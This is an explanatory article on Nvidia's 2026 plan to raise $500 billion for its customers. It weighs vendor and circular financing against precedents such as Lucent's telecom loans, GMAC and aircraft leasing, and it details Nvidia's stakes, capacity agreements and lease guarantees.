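# Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan: vendor financing and the question of circular demand

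## How a supplier can finance its own customers

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In August 2026 it announced a plan, with six financial firms, to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. This raises the question of how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips is independent of Nvidia.

A sale is usually evidence that the buyer wanted the product enough to spend their own money on it, or could persuade a bank to lend. That evidence is weaker when the seller provides the money. In *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (2025), the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn warned that such deals may give investors an inflated idea of demand for AI, but noted that suppliers in many industries finance their customers to some degree.

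### Vendor financing and circular financing

Vendor financing is when a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. Some writers use the term only for loans. TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* uses it that way, and also reports a leaked memo in which Nvidia denied relying on vendor financing. That denial is easier to defend under the narrower definition. The Financial Times article *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026) uses the broader definition, and treats share purchases and guarantees as new versions of the old practice of helping customers buy more than they could afford on their own.

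Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier's money or credit helps pay for purchases that the supplier then reports as revenue. Definitions of this term also vary, so people can agree on the facts of a contract and still disagree about whether it is circular. Analysts at UBS Global Wealth Management, quoted in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk*, ask only whether "suppliers help fund purchases of their own products and services". A supplier who guarantees a customer's bank loan might well meet that test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, applies a stricter test in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. It looks for a reciprocal deal in which a chip maker or one of the largest cloud companies takes shares in an AI business, and the business commits to buying chips or computing power in return. The guaranteed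 bank loan fails this test, and BIS would class it as arm's-length financing.

Neither definition implies fraud. Kahn separates both practices from "round-tripping", in which one company pays another for services and the second agrees to buy equipment of equal value, often just before the end of a quarter, to lift reported sales. The Financial Times objects even to the word "circular", arguing that the supplier gives nothing away, since it has the revenue and still owns a stake, and that the customer need not spend the investment on chips. But a customer that spends the supplier's $10 on wages has $10 of other money free for chips, which weakens the second argument. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the customer could have bought the chips without the supplier's help than to trace particular dollars.

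The International Monetary Fund observed in April 2026 that some AI firms were relying more on circular financing, but thought the effect on financial stability was modest for now. The Bank for International Settlements sounded more worried in June, partly because companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly.

### Four forms of support

The most direct way for a supplier to finance a customer is to buy shares in it. The supplier pays cash up front, and the customer never has to pay it back. If the customer fails, its lenders have first claim on what remains, so the supplier will probably lose its whole investment, but no more. If the customer does well, the supplier profits from both the chips and the shares.

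A stake also makes it easier for the customer to borrow from others. Kahn reported in September 2025 that start-ups building data centres had often paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a large established company. Kahn also reported that Nvidia's backing brought the rate down towards the lower range. On a $10 loan, a fall from 15% to that range would save 60 to 90 cents a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared the supplier to parents who co-sign a mortgage. The comparison slightly overstates the lender's protection, because a shareholder does not guarantee the loan and can let the customer fail.

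Ordinary investors press a young company to spend less on equipment. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which is mainly about cloud companies that invest in AI developers, argues that this pressure disappears entirely when the investor also sells the equipment. That seems too strong where the supplier is one shareholder among many, but the supplier still has less reason than the others to object to a large order.

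The second form is lending. The supplier again pays out cash at the start, unless it ships the goods and waits for payment. Hudson Labs, which summarises company filings, lists extended payment terms among the sources of credit risk at Nvidia. When a borrower fails, the supplier loses the unpaid balance, less anything it recovers from selling the collateral. Leasing is similar, but the supplier keeps ownership of the chips and collects rent. The supplier then bears the chips' fall in value, as Kahn points out, and may be left with chips that nobody wants.

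A supplier can guarantee a customer's loan or lease, which means it promises to pay if the customer does not. The supplier pays nothing when it signs, and the customer gets better terms from the bank or landlord. Nvidia describes guarantees of this type, covering some customers' data-centre leases, in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026. The supplier can lose as much as the contract's limit, which may mean paying years of rent on a building it never meant to occupy. The Financial Times considers guarantees riskier than shares because they can "turn a valuation problem into a solvency problem". A supplier has already paid for any shares that become worthless, but it must find new cash to honour a guarantee, probably at a time when other customers are in trouble too.

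The last form is a promise to buy the customer's output. A company buys chips and rents out computing time on them, and the chip supplier agrees to buy whatever time nobody else rents. Under the agreements that Nvidia describes in the same quarterly report, the customer may withdraw capacity from Nvidia and sell it to others at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity. The supplier therefore pays gradually, and mostly when demand is weak. It can lose money even if the customer stays solvent. Nvidia can use the computing time it buys for its own research, so the supplier's loss is the difference between the price and what that time is worth to it. If the customer fails and can no longer run the machines, the supplier would ordinarily owe nothing for undelivered capacity, but it would lose anything it had paid in advance.

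If a customer it has financed fails, the supplier loses that customer's future orders as well as the money it had at risk, whichever form of financing it chose. The Financial Times calls this a double blow.

### A $10 sale

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company has paid to make what it sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to 26 July 2026 and 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October. It forecast 71% to 72% for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At a 75% margin, chips that sell for $10 cost $2.50 to make.

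Suppose the supplier pays $10 for new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The supplier gets its $10 back but has spent $2.50 making the chips, so it ends up with $2.50 less cash. Its accounts look much healthier because they show $10 of revenue, $7.50 of gross profit and a stake that cost $10. If the stake proves worthless, the supplier must write off the $10, which turns the $7.50 profit into a $2.50 loss overall, matching the fall in cash. But the write-off is recorded later, under investment gains and losses, so the reported revenue does not change.

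If an outside lender lends the customer the $10 instead, the supplier receives $10 after spending $2.50, leaving it $7.50 up in cash. It reports the same revenue and gross profit as before, so a reader who saw only those two figures could not tell the sales apart. If the customer fails and the chips have no resale value, the lender loses its $10 and the supplier keeps its $7.50.

The table adds a case in which the supplier guarantees the entire outside loan. It excludes interest, tax and running costs, and assumes nobody recovers anything from a failed customer.

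| Source of the $10 | Supplier's cash after the sale | Supplier's cash if the customer fails | Lender's position if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares | $2.50 down | $2.50 down | No lender |
| Outside lender, no guarantee | $7.50 up | $7.50 up | $10 down |
| Outside lender, supplier guarantees all of it | $7.50 up | $2.50 down | Repaid in full |

A full guarantee leaves the supplier in the same position as the share purchase, but later. In every row, a failure leaves the supplier and the lender a combined $2.50 worse off, which is what the chips cost to make. The financing determines how they split that loss, including whether one of them makes a profit while the other loses more than $2.50.

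Because of its high margin, the supplier that bought shares breaks even if its $10 stake ends up worth only $2.50. A manufacturer with a 20% margin would have spent $8 making the goods, so it would need the stake to be worth at least $8. Financing customers is therefore cheaper for a company like Nvidia than for most manufacturers.

But that reasoning holds only if the chips had no other buyer. If a customer with its own cash was waiting for the same chips, the supplier could have made the same $7.50 without taking a stake, so the failed investment cost it the full $10. The cost of vendor financing therefore depends on how much independent demand there was, which can't be determined from revenue or gross profit.

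### How outside money reaches the chips

In the example, the outside lender dealt directly with the customer. In practice, there is often a special-purpose entity between them, a company that exists to own one set of assets and borrow against them. Its lenders rely on those assets for repayment. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for data centres. Sponsors put some of their own money into the entity, which borrows the rest, largely from private credit funds and other institutions, and buys or builds the data centre. A technology company signs a long contract to use it, and the entity repays its lenders out of the rent. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the same arrangement for chips, in which the entity buys them and an AI company leases them or commits to using them.

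The offtaker is the customer that has contracted to use and pay for the capacity. Lenders care a lot about who the offtaker is because its payments repay their loans. It may be an AI developer or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI computing capacity (Nvidia's filings use the term "AI cloud"). A neocloud that acts as offtaker must find its own tenants, which puts one more business between the lender and the customers who ultimately pay.

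A lease may end before the rent has covered the whole debt. The rest has to come from the chips' residual value, which is what they can still earn from a sale or further rent when the lease or loan ends. If the entity borrows $10 and the rent repays $7, the lenders need $3 from the used chips. If the chips bring in only $1, there is a $2 shortfall. A supplier can offer to cover part of that shortfall. Such a guarantee covers the risk that the chips are worth less than expected, not the risk that the customer fails to pay its rent.

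The BIS calls arrangements like this "shadow borrowing". The user of the data centre has promised to pay for many years, which is much like a debt, but most of the borrowing is on the entity's balance sheet rather than the user's.

### Three questions about the same sale

People who argue over circular demand often have different concerns. Some want to know whose money paid for the chips. Others doubt that end users, the firms and individuals who pay for AI services, will ever spend enough to support the purchase, or worry about who will lose money if they don't.

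Nvidia raised the charge of circularity itself in its August 2026 statement, and replied that independent institutions would supply the capital and make their own decisions about each project. This is a real difference from a supplier buying shares in its customer, because the capital comes from outsiders. But an offtaker could still lease chips from an entity that outsiders financed and pay the rent with cash that the supplier had invested in the offtaker a year earlier. Kahn describes chains in which a supplier holds stakes in both an AI company and that company's cloud provider, and he found it hard to work out what money was going where.

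A signed lease does not show whether end users will pay enough, because a young AI company can pay rent for years out of money from investors. Nvidia replies that its financial partners will examine demand, cash flow and residual value before they commit. A supplier eager for the order may have no reason to doubt the customer's forecasts, but a lender with its own money at stake does, so an outside lender's willingness to lend is some evidence of demand. Lenders also rely on forecasts, however, and these can be wrong. The law firm BCLP thinks the real question for lenders is whether computing capacity can produce "durable, transferable cash flows" as the technology changes. One risk, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), is that an AI developer might find a vastly more efficient method and need far less computing power.

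Companies can also overbuild without financing from their suppliers. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant market positions and estimates that they invest around 50% more than is socially efficient. The percentage is a model estimate calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, not a direct measurement. In the model, competition drives the excess, so it could occur even if every dollar came from lenders with no connection to a chip maker.

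Outside financing changes who bears the losses. Axios expects much of the capital to come through securitisation, in which a firm pools loans or leases and sells investors claims on the payments. This would spread the exposure across insurers, pension systems and sovereign wealth funds. Roytburg describes the investment managers as middlemen who place the debt with these institutions. The people who judge the risk may therefore not bear most of it. Any guarantee the supplier gives shifts part of the loss back to the supplier.

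Switching from the supplier's money to a lender's doesn't make the customer any safer and can make it less safe. A customer that sold shares to its supplier has no repayments to miss, but one that borrowed the same $10 can default as soon as its income falls short.

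## Earlier cases of supplier lending: telecoms, cars and aircraft

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz counted 47 young American telephone carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Several owed money to their equipment suppliers, and those loans have become the usual comparison for Nvidia's plan. Car and aircraft makers also help customers finance their purchases, with much better results.

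### Lucent, Nortel and the new carriers

A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. The new carriers needed switches, cable and radio links long before they had many subscribers. Lucent Technologies, an equipment maker that AT&T spun off that year, lent them money to buy its products. Nortel of Canada, Cisco and Motorola did the same. Some customers would not let a supplier bid unless it offered financing, according to Lucent's annual report to regulators, *Form 10-K* (2001).

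At the end of September 2000, Lucent had committed $8.1 billion to its customers, $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees, but customers were using only $2.0 billion of it. A year later Lucent had cut its commitments to $5.3 billion, but the amount in use had risen to $3.0 billion. Customers tend to draw on a supplier's credit line when other lenders turn them away, so the undrawn part can be a greater risk to the supplier than the drawn part.

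Nortel's chief executive told eWeek, in *Vendor Financing Backfires*, that the company's financing commitments had fallen from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion three months later. *CFO* magazine warned against reading too much into such falls, because suppliers' balance sheets showed only the commitments they had not yet passed on to others.

Telecom suppliers sold many of their loans to other investors. IJGlobal's *Inside the vending machine* (2000) reported in April of that year that they were selling them faster than banks sold theirs, sometimes through securitisation, to free up cash for more lending. Third-party capital is therefore not new to supplier finance. Lucent also planned to sell its loans, but warned in 2001 that weak demand from banks and investors might force it to keep them for longer.

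Investor demand for these loans affected Lucent's reported sales as well as its cash. Lucent could record revenue from a financed sale only if it was reasonably sure of collecting the money, and it counted its ability to sell the loan as evidence that it would. It could therefore report a sale to a weak customer immediately while investors were buying the loans, but once they stopped, it had to defer revenue it was no longer reasonably sure of collecting.

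Lucent told its shareholders that it evaluated borrowers in a disciplined way. But its treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, told the magazine Treasury & Risk (2002) that the sales team had pushed the finance department aside and that warnings about customers' credit had been ignored.

Lucent set aside $500 million to cover bad debts and losses on customer loans in fiscal 2000, $2.2 billion in 2001 and $1.3 billion in 2002. Three customers' projects accounted for about $1.3 billion of the 2001 figure. Telsim, a Turkish mobile carrier that borrowed from Motorola, missed a $728 million payment on $2 billion of financing, according to Treasury & Risk (2001).

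Lucent had bigger problems than bad loans. In fiscal 2001 it also took $10.2 billion of charges for restructuring and for assets that had lost value. Its revenue fell by 26% that year and by 42% the next. Lucent would have lost much of that revenue even if it had lent nothing, though the fall might have started from a lower peak.

The loan losses are also separate from Lucent's accounting fraud, since a loan can fail even when the lender's accounts are accurate. The SEC, the US securities regulator, brought a $1.1 billion fraud case over revenue that Lucent should not have recorded, from sales it had won with undisclosed side agreements, credits and other incentives.

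### Winstar, from loan to bankruptcy

Winstar Communications was building a worldwide broadband network. After the company failed, its bankruptcy trustee sued Lucent, and the bankruptcy court heard 39 witnesses over 21 days. Federal appeals judge Dolores Sloviter recounted these events in *In re Winstar Communications, Inc* (2009).

In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured by nearly everything Winstar owned. Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges. The loan looked successful at first. In May 2000 a group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion, and Winstar used this and other money to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. By then it had also raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion by selling debt to the public.

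Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it immediately opened another $2 billion credit line, under which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. Winstar's purchases from Lucent then began to follow Lucent's reporting calendar, averaging eight times as much in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Some of the goods Winstar bought never left Lucent's warehouse.

In September 2000 Lucent needed more revenue before the quarter closed, and Winstar agreed to buy $135 million of software from it. The bankruptcy court found that less than $20 million of the software had any value to Winstar. It also found that Lucent had agreed to credits that Winstar would receive before it had to pay for the software. Lucent's own money thus came back to it as revenue. Lucent later conceded that it had accounted for the sale improperly.

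That autumn Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million. Lucent's contract with Winstar entitled Lucent to the proceeds. Winstar asked to keep at least half, but Lucent threatened to stop lending, and in December Winstar paid Lucent $188 million. Winstar's debt had by then passed the level at which Lucent could demand that Winstar refinance. Lucent delayed that demand, which would have exposed Winstar's condition, until the Siemens loan and new money from shareholders had arrived.

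Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April 2001, owing Lucent $700 million. Lucent argued that it had only driven a hard bargain and that Winstar had won concessions too. The courts disagreed, ruling that the two companies had not dealt at arm's length, and let the trustee recover the $188 million.

A lender with nothing to sell would have had no reason to press unneeded software on Winstar, which is a good argument for having outsiders make the loans. But outside banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion eleven months before it failed, so their willingness to lend was poor evidence that its network would be profitable.

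### The "80%" and "20 times" figures

*Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Plan Is 20 Times What the Telecom Bubble*, an article from the investment site Motley Fool reposted by Webull, includes two numbers from this period that recur in discussions of Nvidia's plan.

The article puts the suppliers' losses at between one-third and 80% of their loan portfolios. Tunguz had given almost the same range in October 2025, but his footnote cites only "industry analysis". Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) provides a check on one supplier. Lucent's reserves, meaning the losses it had allowed for, were $2.1 billion on the $3.0 billion in use at September 2001, or 70%. A year later they were about $950 million on $1.1 billion, or 86%.

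So 80% is a believable figure for what Lucent expected to lose on the money still outstanding after the crash, but not for the share it lost of everything it lent. Neither calculation includes the $1.2 billion that Winstar repaid in May 2000. The loans left in 2002 were probably the worst ones, since good loans are easier to collect or sell. Lucent's 2001 reserves were only 26% of the $8.1 billion it had promised in September 2000. Reserves are also estimates, and Lucent's turned out somewhat too high. In fiscal 2003 it recovered a net $223 million, mostly from debts it had expected to lose entirely.

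The "20 times" figure comes from dividing Nvidia's $500 billion target by the $25.6 billion of financing that the consultancy McKinsey estimated nine telecom suppliers had extended by the end of 2000. The division is correct, but the amounts aren't directly comparable. Euromoney's *vendor finance the accidental credit investors* described McKinsey's total as what the suppliers themselves had at risk. Nvidia's figure is a target for capital from others, and The Wall Street Journal's *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* reported in November 2026 that the six firms had not yet put up any of it.

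The Motley Fool article acknowledges that Nvidia would not be the lender and that the multiple would be smaller if more telecom lending were counted. It does not adjust for inflation. Tunguz converts Lucent's $8.1 billion to about $15 billion in 2024 dollars, and the same conversion would reduce "20 times" to about 11 times.

The suppliers' $25.6 billion would be more fairly compared with Nvidia's own loans, shareholdings and guarantees, and the $500 billion with everything that banks and bond investors lent to the carriers. Banks and bond investors lent far more than the suppliers did, including $2.75 billion to Winstar alone.

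### Cars and GMAC

Axios compared Nvidia's plan to a "new-school GMAC". General Motors founded the General Motors Acceptance Corporation in 1919 to lend to dealers stocking its cars and to customers buying them. GMAC raised much of its money from outside investors so, like Nvidia's plan, it used third-party capital to finance a manufacturer's sales.

A car is good security partly because it outlasts the loan. A car bought with a five-year loan will probably run for more than ten years, and every monthly payment reduces the debt. In the first year or two the car may be worth less than the balance, which is one reason lenders ask for a deposit. If the buyer stops paying, the lender can send the car to auction, where dealers know roughly what that model should fetch, and any other household can drive it as it is. Car lenders also have many borrowers, who mostly pay out of wages from unrelated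 employers, so one default does not make the next much more likely.

GMAC still nearly collapsed, mainly because of mortgages. It had entered the mortgage business in 1985, and its mortgage subsidiary lost billions of dollars when American house prices fell after 2006. The US Treasury put about $17 billion into GMAC (now Ally Financial) in 2008 and 2009.

When petrol prices jumped in 2008, Americans stopped buying large trucks, and GMAC had to write down its leases because the trucks would be worth less on their return than it had assumed. Spreading the leases over many customers did not help, since all the trucks lost value for the same reason. In October GMAC, struggling to raise money, restricted its car loans to buyers with credit scores of at least 700, and General Motors lost sales when it was already in trouble. A manufacturer whose customers depend on outside capital can lose sales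 when investors pull back, even if every borrower pays on time.

### Aircraft

Airlines fail often, yet investors have lent against aircraft for decades. A passenger jet usually flies for 20 years or more. A new model may burn 15% to 20% less fuel than the one before it, which lowers the price of older jets without making them useless. Airlines around the world fly the same few models, so an owner who takes a jet back from a bankrupt airline can lease it to one in another country.

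The law speeds up repossession. A bankrupt American airline generally has 60 days to make up its missed payments or return the aircraft, and the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, strengthened lenders' rights in many other countries.

Boeing and Airbus have finance operations, but banks, bond investors and leasing companies provide most of the money for aircraft purchases. The manufacturers have sometimes guaranteed part of an aircraft's future value, and those guarantees are a closer precedent for Nvidia's possible residual-value support than Lucent's loans are.

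Even good collateral has not protected every investor. GPA, an Irish leasing company, ordered hundreds of jets in the late 1980s. The Gulf War and a recession soon cut demand for air travel, and although the jets could still earn money, GPA had committed to more of them than airlines wanted. Its public share offering failed in 1992, and General Electric's finance arm took over managing most of its fleet.

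Telecom equipment was much worse collateral. A switch is worth most where it is installed, with subscribers connected to it. The most likely buyers of a failed carrier's equipment were other new carriers, many of which were also failing. Nortel had extended a $150 million credit line to a carrier called NETtel. After NETtel went bankrupt, eWeek reported, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, or 14% of the credit line. Despite this risk, some suppliers had given customers up to nine years to repay.

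Some lenders took on even more of the risk that a business plan would fail. Jato Communications, an internet carrier in Denver, used a $50 million credit line from Lucent to buy virtually all its network equipment, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001). Jato could hardly have started without the loan, and Lucent's security for it was Jato's network.

### Tests for AI chips

The differences between these cases suggest five things to check about a loan against AI chips.

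| What to check | More like cars or aircraft if | More like telecom equipment if |
|---|---|---|
| Loan balance and resale price | The chips would usually sell for more than the remaining debt | The chips lose value faster than the borrower repays |
| Other users | Solvent companies in varied businesses would rent the chips | The likely users are AI companies that rely on the same investors |
| Source of the rent | The offtaker pays out of sales to its own customers | The offtaker pays out of newly raised money |
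| Repossession | A lender can put the chips back to work quickly and cheaply | Most of their value depends on one building or one customer |
| Approval of the loan | The lender bears the loss and earns nothing from the chip sale | The supplier makes the decision or protects the lender from loss |

Today's resale prices cannot settle the first two rows. Lenders need the collateral most when borrowers are failing, and if several large AI companies failed together, their chips would reach the market just as demand for computing fell. This is wrong-way risk, where collateral loses value in the same conditions that make borrowers default. Jets and trucks carry it too, so the lender's loss depends on how far prices would fall and how much of the original price it lent. If chips cost $10 and later sell for $5, a lender still owed $4 can recover everything, but one still owed $8 loses $3. Lenders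 have some reason for caution, since Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors valued the chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia did.

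## Nvidia's stakes, purchases and guarantees before August 2026

When lenders hesitate to accept chips as security, the supplier can put up its own money or credit instead. Nvidia did little of this until the autumn of 2025. In January 2025 it valued its stakes in private companies at $3.4 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to regulators. By July 2026 it valued them at $47.9 billion. That figure excludes $12.3 billion that Nvidia had moved to another category, mostly because the companies' shares had begun trading publicly.

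### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is an American neocloud that began by mining cryptocurrency. Nvidia bought shares in it and signed a cloud services agreement with it in April 2023. Nvidia bought another $250 million of shares when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. The share price then rose sharply, and at the end of June Nvidia's 24.3 million shares were worth about $3.96 billion, or $163 each (Cryptonewz, 2025).

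In September 2025 Nvidia and CoreWeave signed a $6.3 billion order that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave has not sold to other customers. If Nvidia paid the full amount, the payments would average about $950 million a year.

Barclays analysts, quoted in The Star's *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order* (2025), called the deal a backstop. They welcomed it because investors had doubted that CoreWeave could find enough customers besides Microsoft and OpenAI, its two largest, to fill its data centres. Nvidia said in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) that large data centres take a long time to build and that the agreement ensured capacity would exist when needed. Both explanations can be true, but by Barclays' account Nvidia was supporting CoreWeave where investors doubted demand.

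CoreWeave's share price later fell, and in January 2026 Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. At that price, Nvidia's original holding was worth only about $2.1 billion. Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion* argues that the share purchase and the capacity order together made Nvidia less like a supplier. They allowed CoreWeave to expand before it had found all its tenants.

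### Renting capacity from neoclouds

Nvidia had already agreed to rent chips back from another neocloud, Lambda. Tomás (2025), writing for the trade site RCR Wireless, put the deal at $1.5 billion for 18,000 chips over five years. That is about $83,000 a chip, although cloud rent normally also covers the building, electricity and staff. Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip but spreads the cost of renting it back over the years of the contract, so this kind of deal raises profit at first and lowers it later.

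Some of these agreements are unusual because the neocloud can sell the capacity to someone else. Suppose Nvidia agrees to pay $10 for a year's use of some machines. If another customer offers $12, the neocloud can take the machines back, and Nvidia no longer owes the $10. If the best outside offer is $6, the neocloud leaves the machines with Nvidia and collects $10. This is a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which the holder normally has to pay for. It also helps the neocloud borrow, because a lender can count on at least $10 from a company with Nvidia's credit.

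As of October 2025, Nvidia had promised to pay cloud companies $26 billion for computing capacity, including $6 billion in each of the next two fiscal years. Nvidia said the cloud companies could reduce, terminate or resell "some" of this capacity, so not all of the $26 billion was a backstop. It expected to use the capacity for its own research and for its cloud service, DGX Cloud.

Nvidia (2026) reported that the total had reached $30 billion by late April 2026, and now gave research as the main use. It expected to pay about $6 billion of this over the following nine months, or $2 billion a quarter. Its research and development cost $6.3 billion in the April quarter, and the computing and infrastructure part of that had more than doubled in a year. Nvidia could plausibly use everything it had promised to rent, so it would be wrong to count the whole $30 billion as support for customers.

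Nvidia also began to take a share of neoclouds' revenue. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, explained the terms in remarks quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* (2026). Nvidia earns revenue when it sells the equipment and, if the deal meets certain criteria, also receives part of what the neocloud later earns from other customers. The share partly compensates Nvidia for the risk of weak demand, but makes its income depend even more on the neoclouds' sales.

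Kress also said that Nvidia had signed data-centre leases of about 15 years and expected to transfer them to other companies. Until then, Nvidia is the tenant and owes the rent. This is a stronger commitment than guaranteeing a customer's lease, where Nvidia would pay only if the customer defaulted.

### The first lease guarantees

Between late July and late October 2025, Nvidia guaranteed a customer's data-centre lease for the first time. The customer, which Nvidia did not name, used Nvidia's creditworthiness to secure a type of building that was in short supply. In return, it gave Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy the customer's shares at a set price. Nvidia could owe up to $860 million under the guarantee, a limit that falls as the customer pays its rent over five years.

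Nvidia was well protected on this first deal. The customer put $470 million, enough to cover 55% of Nvidia's maximum loss, into escrow, an account that a third party controls. The customer had also signed a contract to sell the computing capacity. If the customer defaulted and these protections proved insufficient, Nvidia could take over the lease and use the building or sublet it.

Later guarantees gave Nvidia less protection. Its maximum exposure had grown to $3.5 billion by January 2026, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. Three months later, the escrow stood at $712 million, or 20% of the exposure. The guarantees after the first added about $2.7 billion of exposure but only about $240 million of escrow. Nvidia still valued the guarantees as immaterial in its accounts, which suggests it thought defaults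 were unlikely.

These guarantees covered what Nvidia calls "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the building without its computers). They did not protect anyone against a fall in chip prices. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes a later deal for OpenAI in Ohio that went further by including a residual-value commitment.

### OpenAI: $100 billion becomes $30 billion

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would pay in stages, roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

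The analyst firm New Street Research estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. At a 75% gross margin, that equipment would cost Nvidia about $8.8 billion to make, so Nvidia would end up about $16 billion ahead even if its OpenAI shares became worthless. But the plan depended more on outside money than on Nvidia's, because the other $25 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

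The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest. In November, Nvidia told regulators only that it had "an opportunity to invest", and Kress told analysts in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the companies were still working towards a definitive agreement. In its annual report the following February, Nvidia said that it was finalising a deal but might not complete it.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was preparing to go public. Nvidia did not pay the $30 billion all at once; its investments in all private companies and infrastructure funds totalled $18.6 billion in the quarter to 26 April.

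OpenAI was not buying its chips directly from Nvidia at the time of the letter. Kress said that Nvidia served it through the cloud companies Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave, which Nvidia partly owns, had a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore use Nvidia's investment to pay CoreWeave for time on chips that CoreWeave had bought from Nvidia.

### Anthropic, xAI and other developers

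In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, and its initial commitment to Nvidia systems was for up to one gigawatt. The deal meets the Bank for International Settlements' strict test for circular financing, because suppliers took shares and the customer promised purchases. Anthropic said in February 2026 that a new funding round included part of the Nvidia and Microsoft investments.

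Kress said that Anthropic was adopting Nvidia's technology for the first time. That was an exaggeration, since Anthropic had said a month earlier that it used Nvidia's chips alongside Google's and Amazon's. Kress also noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in about ten months. A company growing that fast would have needed a great deal of computing whether or not Nvidia invested, so the investment may have done more to win that business from Google and Amazon than to create it.

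Nvidia also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026. Press reports had put Nvidia's part at up to $2 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with its own shares the following month, so Nvidia's stake in xAI became a stake in SpaceX. Kress said Nvidia had also invested in the AI developers Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines.

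Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) put its spending on the shares of partners and customers much higher, at $70 billion. That total appears to include $40.6 billion of "marketable securities", a category that also covers government and corporate bonds. Bloomberg reported $26.6 billion of such purchases for the previous year, yet Nvidia held only $381 million of publicly traded shares when that year ended. Most of that year's purchases must have been bonds, so the $70 billion is a poor measure of Nvidia's support for customers.

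So far, Nvidia's return on its stakes has been mostly paper profit. Share gains added $23.7 billion to its pre-tax income in the first half of fiscal 2027, and about $20 billion of that came from revaluing shares it still held. Not all of the gains depend on AI customers, since Nvidia also owns shares in the chipmaker Intel.

### The argument over circular demand in late 2025

When Nvidia announced the OpenAI letter, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, predicted that it would add to existing worries about circularity. Kahn's warning about an inflated picture of demand appeared the same month. In November, Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused Nvidia of funding loss-making companies so they could order its chips. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers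 were funding almost all the customers. Burry had disclosed options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell.

Huang told analysts on 19 November that Nvidia saw "something very different" from a bubble. Kress said that cloud companies had sold all their capacity and that customers were fully using even Nvidia's older chips, which is relevant to the dispute over how long chips last. She said Nvidia invested in AI developers so that their models would run well on its systems and more people would build on its software.

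Nvidia gave a fuller answer in a memo to analysts, which leaked later that month. It denied relying on vendor financing and argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere. It also said that customers paid their bills in about 53 days, which matches its accounts for the October quarter, when unpaid bills of $33.4 billion equaled 53 days of sales.

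Nvidia's point about size was also correct at the time. Its new private investments came to about 3% of its revenue in the nine months to October 2025, but they rose to about 19% in the next quarter and 23% in the quarter after that. The table shows how much its other commitments grew over the same six months.

| Nvidia's position | 26 October 2025 | 26 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in private companies | $8.2 billion | $42.3 billion |
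| Publicly traded shares | $3.9 billion | $39.1 billion |
| Further investments promised | $6.5 billion | $27 billion |
| Agreements to rent cloud capacity | $26 billion | $30 billion |
| Maximum exposure on lease guarantees | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
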